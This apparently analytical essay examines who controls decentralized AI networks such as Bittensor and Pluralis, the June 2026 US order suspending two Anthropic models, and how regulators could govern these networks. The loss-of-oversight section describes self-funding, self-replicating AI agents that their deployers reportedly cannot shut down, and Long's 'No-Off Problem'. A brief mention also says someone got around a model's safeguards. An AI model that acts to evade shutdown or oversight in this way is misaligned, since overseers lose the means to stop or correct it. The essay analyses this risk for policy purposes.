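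Supporters of these networks have two good replies to complaints about central control. The first is that a young network needs someone who can fix bugs and stop thieves, and that the developers will give up these powers later. The second is that the code is public, so if the people in charge misbehave, everyone else can fork the network, which means copying it and continuing under new management.

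There is some evidence that Bittensor's developers mean to give up control. They have published a detailed design for the new system, and Steeves says the Opentensor Foundation will dissolve. Several of the foundation's teams have already become independent or are leaving. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that the foundation also handed the main code to a group called Latent 11 in April 2026.

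Dissolving the foundation wouldn't destroy the three keys, and whoever maintains the code would still need the key-holders to install it. Bittensor was already describing a gradual move to community ownership in 2024, but the only formal check on the Triumvirate has since disappeared. The best proof of a real handover would be an upgrade that removes sudo from the chain.

A promise to decentralize later matters even less for a training run. Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train, and Pluralis could have stopped the run at any point. Even if the company gives up its central roles in a future version of Agora, it will still have controlled this run.

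Forking Bittensor is legal because its *Subtensor* software has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Forking is also technically fairly easy, since a dissident group could copy the code and the record of who owns what, remove the sudo key and start a new chain within days. The group would then have to persuade miners, validators and customers to switch, and would need exchanges to trade the new token.

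Covenant AI had a strong grievance and the skills to attempt a fork, but it sold its tokens and left. This is only one case, but it fits the incentives. If the Triumvirate treats one subnet badly, the owners of the other 127 have little reason to risk their income by moving. A fork is more likely if the key-holders harm nearly everyone at once, so the threat of one probably protects the majority better than it protects an unpopular minority. Forking also doesn't help much in an emergency. In July 2024, participants would have needed to agree on a new chain within hours to avoid most of the interruption.

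### Gateways and exchanges

Customers usually reach a network through a gateway, such as Chutes' single web address. The gateway's operator can close a customer's account or stop offering a model, even if miners are willing to keep running it. The operator can also cut off suppliers, as OpenRouter did when it removed three providers after the leaks of customers' prompts. Customers can switch in minutes if another company offers the same model in the same format. Miners may have a harder time, because those on Chutes have no other way to reach customers.

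Exchanges matter to any network that pays in tokens. A miner can swap alpha for TAO on Bittensor's own blockchain but has to find a buyer elsewhere to turn the TAO into ordinary money. If the large exchanges stopped trading TAO, miners could still earn it and might find smaller exchanges or private buyers. But the price would probably fall, and many miners would leave without being ordered to.

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the remaining participants want to continue and can agree on what to do.

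| Layer | Who holds it | What they could stop | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, and governments that restrict exports | Purchases of new GPUs, but not the use of existing ones | Years |
| Internet access | Internet providers and governments | Nodes in one home or one country | Minutes, if nodes elsewhere can take over |
| Code and weights | GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face | New downloads | Hours to days, if someone has a copy |
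| Entry nodes | Usually the developers | Newcomers | Hours, or much longer if they also control admission |
| Storage | Cloudflare for Covenant-72B | The exchange of updates | A few days |
| Coordinators and validators | The validator for Covenant-72B; Pluralis for Pluralis-8B | The whole run | Days for Covenant-72B; for Pluralis-8B, contributors would have had to start again |
| Bittensor's upgrade key | Any two of the Triumvirate's three members | Payments to one subnet or to all of them | Weeks or months, through a fork that might fail |
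| Gateways | The Chutes team, OpenRouter and similar companies | Customers' access, and suppliers' sales | Minutes for most customers, longer for suppliers |
| Exchanges and bridges | The companies and teams that run them | The sale of tokens for ordinary money | Days to months |

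## Do these networks remove the chokepoints in hosting?

A company or government that can stop one network can't necessarily stop people from using the models it runs. Supporters of decentralized AI go further and argue that, with enough independent hosts, nobody could take a model away from its users. That argument has five premises:

1. The model's weights are available.
2. Independent owners have enough hardware to run it.
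3. No party can refuse the work.
4. Users can reach the model and pay for it.
5. The results are good enough to use.

All five conditions have to be true of the same model. A small open-weight model that fits on one gaming graphics card comes closest, while a closed model fails because its developer keeps the weights private.

### Where the weights come from

These networks have trained their own models, but nearly all the good models they offer come from companies that gave them away. Supporters admit this. Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* describes today's open-source AI as dependent on "well-resourced corporates" releasing large models for free.

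Those companies may stop releasing weights. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that nobody can keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make. In his view, companies release weights to attract developers while they are behind, and charge for their models later. The supply may also depend heavily on China. Brukhman writes that roughly 80% of US AI startups build on Chinese open models.

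Long's prediction hasn't come true so far, since companies still release the weights of strong models. One reason may be that there are always developers who can't match the leaders' computing budgets, and, as Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, they compete by releasing weights. Even if a company stops releasing weights, it can't withdraw the copies people already have. The first premise therefore holds for existing open-weight models but is uncertain for future ones.

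### Hardware, hosts, payment and quality

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which would fill the memory of 13 H100s. With compression, one desktop computer can be enough. Kryś and colleagues cite an Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights.

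Independent owners have enough hardware to keep a large model available to some people, but they couldn't quickly replace a mass-market service. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the total would be a trillion tokens a day, more than 12 times what Chutes was probably processing in March 2026.

Individual parties can still refuse work on these networks. Any owner can switch off their GPU, and the Chutes team can stop offering a model. Own Your Mind's *Who actually governs the platform layer* (2026) scored four decentralized platforms on how widely they share decisions about upgrades, money and direction, with results ranging from 2 to 12 out of 20.

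Supporters can reply that a user needs only one host to accept the work. For a popular open-weight model, a decentralized network very likely has such a host, but so do ordinary hosting companies, which compete to run the same models. A decentralized network is most useful when all the ordinary hosts refuse, for instance because their governments have told them to.

Reaching the model and paying for it could be harder than finding a willing host. The best evidence comes from Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' funds to hide who paid whom. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison in 2024, and the program kept running. Hu and Rong take this to show that punishing a developer may not stop the code. But they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash, because the intermediaries that connected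 people to it complied.

Such pressure would probably hurt an AI network more. Ethereum's computers run Tornado Cash along with everything else on the blockchain, but a large language model needs expensive GPUs, and their owners may leave if they can't sell the tokens they earn.

Small models are now good enough for a lot of everyday work. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. Most users could accept a model that is six months behind the best available, though someone who needs the best one for finding software flaws may not.

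| Premise | Small open-weight model | Large open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are available | Yes | Yes, once the developer releases them | No |
| Independent hardware is sufficient | Yes, one PC is enough | Yes for some users, but not for a mass-market service | Irrelevant without the weights |
| No party can refuse | True for someone with their own PC | False of any one host, but another will probably accept | False, because the developer can refuse everyone |
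| Users can reach it and pay | Nobody to reach or pay | Usually, through companies that could come under pressure | Only on the developer's terms |
| Results are good enough | For many everyday tasks | For most tasks | Yes, usually the best |

The argument that these networks remove chokepoints in hosting is strongest for small models, which people can run without any network. It holds partly for large open-weight models, where a network could make the most difference.

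### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Supporters often cite a US export control order from June 2026 as proof that people need decentralized AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer because it couldn't reliably tell in real time who was a foreign national, according to Jones's *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (2026).

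The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the warning came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider.

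Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the government would let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved.

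The chokepoint in the Fable 5 shut-off was possession of the model's weights. Anthropic had never released them, so no decentralized network could have kept the model running. The order would have worked just as well if Anthropic had rented its GPUs from thousands of home users, since the company would still have had to stop serving the model. Jones nevertheless calls the shut-off "the entire argument for decentralized AI" and reports that a related crypto token rose about 30% within 12 hours of the news.

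A decentralized network could have offered Anthropic's customers an open-weight substitute, but so could any conventional host. Anthropic's other models also stayed online. The case is a good argument for open weights and for not relying on a single supplier, but a weak one for decentralized hosting.

It does show that a government can act quickly and with little explanation. If the United States ordered American companies to stop hosting an open-weight model, scattered hosts in other countries could become important, and so could ordinary hosting companies there.

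### Protection against arbitrary shut-offs

The June order affected people around the world, most of whom cannot vote in the United States. Long had complained in 2024 that the countries where companies develop frontier models make rules for users elsewhere who never chose them. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. It said this order had not followed such a process.

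Companies can also make such decisions on their own. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that private firms are making choices of "genuine constitutional consequence" out of public view. It calls a world dominated by frontier models authoritarian in structure, even if the people running the firms mean well.

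Kryś and colleagues focus mainly on the risks of decentralized AI, but they also think wide access could help keep a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. They add that owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, might let a model train on it if the data never left their machines.

On this view, a network is insurance that may be worth having even if it is slower or more expensive than a normal service. It only helps if the network doesn't fail for the same reasons as ordinary hosts, or for reasons of its own. Someone who worries about arbitrary decisions in Washington may not feel much safer relying on any two of Bittensor's three key-holders.

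### Loss of oversight

A company that hosts its own closed model can look for misuse, close accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any copy of the weights it releases. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments keep some control over open-weight models, because running one for many people takes expensive hardware that is usually in large data centres. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that control too and leave no obvious operator to hold responsible.

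Hu and Rong distinguish two problems. In an accountability gap, the authorities can't identify anyone to give an order to. In an incapacitation gap, they know who is responsible, but that person can't stop the system. Tornado Cash is an example of an incapacitation gap.

Hu and Rong's most extreme case is Spore.fun, a group of AI agents that issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and launch new agents. The agents run on trusted hardware, which hides a program from the machine's owner. Hu and Rong write that even the people who deployed the agents can't shut them down, but the owner can still turn the machine off, and the agent then needs another willing host.

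Long worries about what happens when hosts do want to continue, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". If a model trained by many participants turned out to be dangerous, stopping it would require all of them to withdraw their computers within a short time, although many would be earning money from it. Long suggests that outsiders might derail a dangerous training run by deliberately contributing bad work, but good checks on participants' work could make the problem worse by preventing this.

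Hu and Rong believe that a system can become ungovernable even if no part of it is fully decentralized. Their claim is more convincing for an open-weight model with copies in many places than for a single network. Pluralis, for example, could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run by switching off the machines with the first or last layers.

So far, the release of model weights has caused most of the loss of oversight. Decentralized networks could add to it by making large models easier to run without a big hosting company, but nearly all of today's networks have an operator whom a government could contact.

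### Why networks may matter little

Many people who want a model that nobody else can switch off don't need a decentralized network, because they can run a small model at home or a larger one on an ordinary rented server.

Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. The same test applies to its benefits. People can already run open-weight models on ordinary computers, and at present the networks mostly add output that is cheaper while subsidies last and another way to pay for it.

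This seems the most accurate view of inference today. It could become less accurate if governments imposed much stricter rules on hosting companies, because a network outside those rules would then offer something that ordinary servers didn't. Both the hopes and the fears about these networks mainly concern that situation. A network that can resist an unjust order can also resist a justified one, so its protection comes with some loss of oversight.

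### What changes for regulators

Many proposed rules assume that training a powerful model takes a large data centre that governments can find. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set one such threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B used. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training limits which models these rules can reach, at least if enforcement depends on data centres.

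*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. It also describes a more radical objection from the researcher Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure.

Mueller's argument goes too far, because governments can find the largest training runs without watching every computer. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that this could become harder if reinforcement learning, which needs less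 communication between chips, makes up more of the training.

The falling amount of computing needed to train a model is probably a bigger problem for compute thresholds than training spread across many sites. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years at the low end of that range, or in less than seven months at the high end. This would undermine a fixed threshold even if every model were trained in a data centre.

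Rules for hosts have a different weakness, because they only work if somebody can carry them out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Chutes could in principle do this at its gateway, but nobody could do it in a network without one.

Hu and Rong therefore want to build rules into the networks' own software, such as limits on resources or compulsory transparency, which would apply whether or not anyone could identify the operator. However, someone has to write and update that software. If a small group can do so, regulators have an identifiable group to deal with, and if nobody can, it is hard to see how a government would get its rules adopted. Hu and Rong also warn that rule by protocol could become unaccountable power.

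### Chips, releases, gateways and payments

Governments would still have several ways to influence these networks. For training, the main one is controlling access to chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs, so export controls remain relevant.

Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, recommends tracking chips and keeping their production in a small number of factories. He also suggests encouraging small buyers to rent chips remotely instead of owning them. Remote renting would make monitoring easier but leave the hardware with a few large companies, which supporters of decentralized AI are trying to avoid. Chip controls limit inference much less than training, because many people already own a computer that can run a small model.

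The decision to release weights is the most powerful point of control for any one model, but that control ends once the weights are out. Barnett notes that nobody has solved how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A government that wants a say in who can use a model therefore needs it before the release. ABC News reports that a US executive order created a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. OpenAI also temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the government's request.

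Restricting releases has a downside too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights, compares them to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Hu and Rong think this comparison understates the difficulty, because people can retrain a model for purposes its developer never expected.

Gateways and payment services are the best remaining points of control over hosting. As with Tornado Cash, pressure on them could greatly reduce the number of users without eliminating the service. That may be enough to limit ordinary misuse, but if even a few determined users could cause a disaster with a model, only preventing its release or training would be reliable.

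### Who would control weights that nobody can extract

Pluralis has proposed making weights unextractable by regularly scrambling a model's layers so that no participant can assemble a working copy. This would restore some of the control that open weights give up. In Long's version, people would need credentials to use the model, which contributors would earn by supplying computing power and could transfer to others. Any change to the model would have to go through the network's governance, so no single person could remove its safeguards.

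This control would formally belong to the contributors in proportion to the computing they supplied, which favours whoever owns the most GPUs. But the party that admits nodes and updates the software could have more power in practice, and for Pluralis-8B that party was Pluralis. In a September 2026 test of a model with 13 billion weights, Pluralis let nodes pass work directly to each other instead of through central trainers. This removes one central role, but a company that decides who may join would still have a great deal of power.

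Users would be more dependent on the network than they are with an open-weight model, because they couldn't keep a copy. The model could also disappear if too many nodes left. Suppose 200 nodes hold 10 copies of each of 20 stages. If a random half of them went offline at once, the chance that every stage still had at least one copy would be:

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 98%

If 90% went offline, it would be:

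(1 − 0.9¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The model would be lost unless somebody had saved a version of the missing layers that still matched the others. An open-weight model, by contrast, can be recovered as long as one person has a copy of its weights.

Unextractable weights would therefore make a model easier to lose by accident, but they wouldn't give anyone outside the network a reliable way to stop it. Long and colleagues would rely on the participants to monitor the model, but those participants would also earn money from it.
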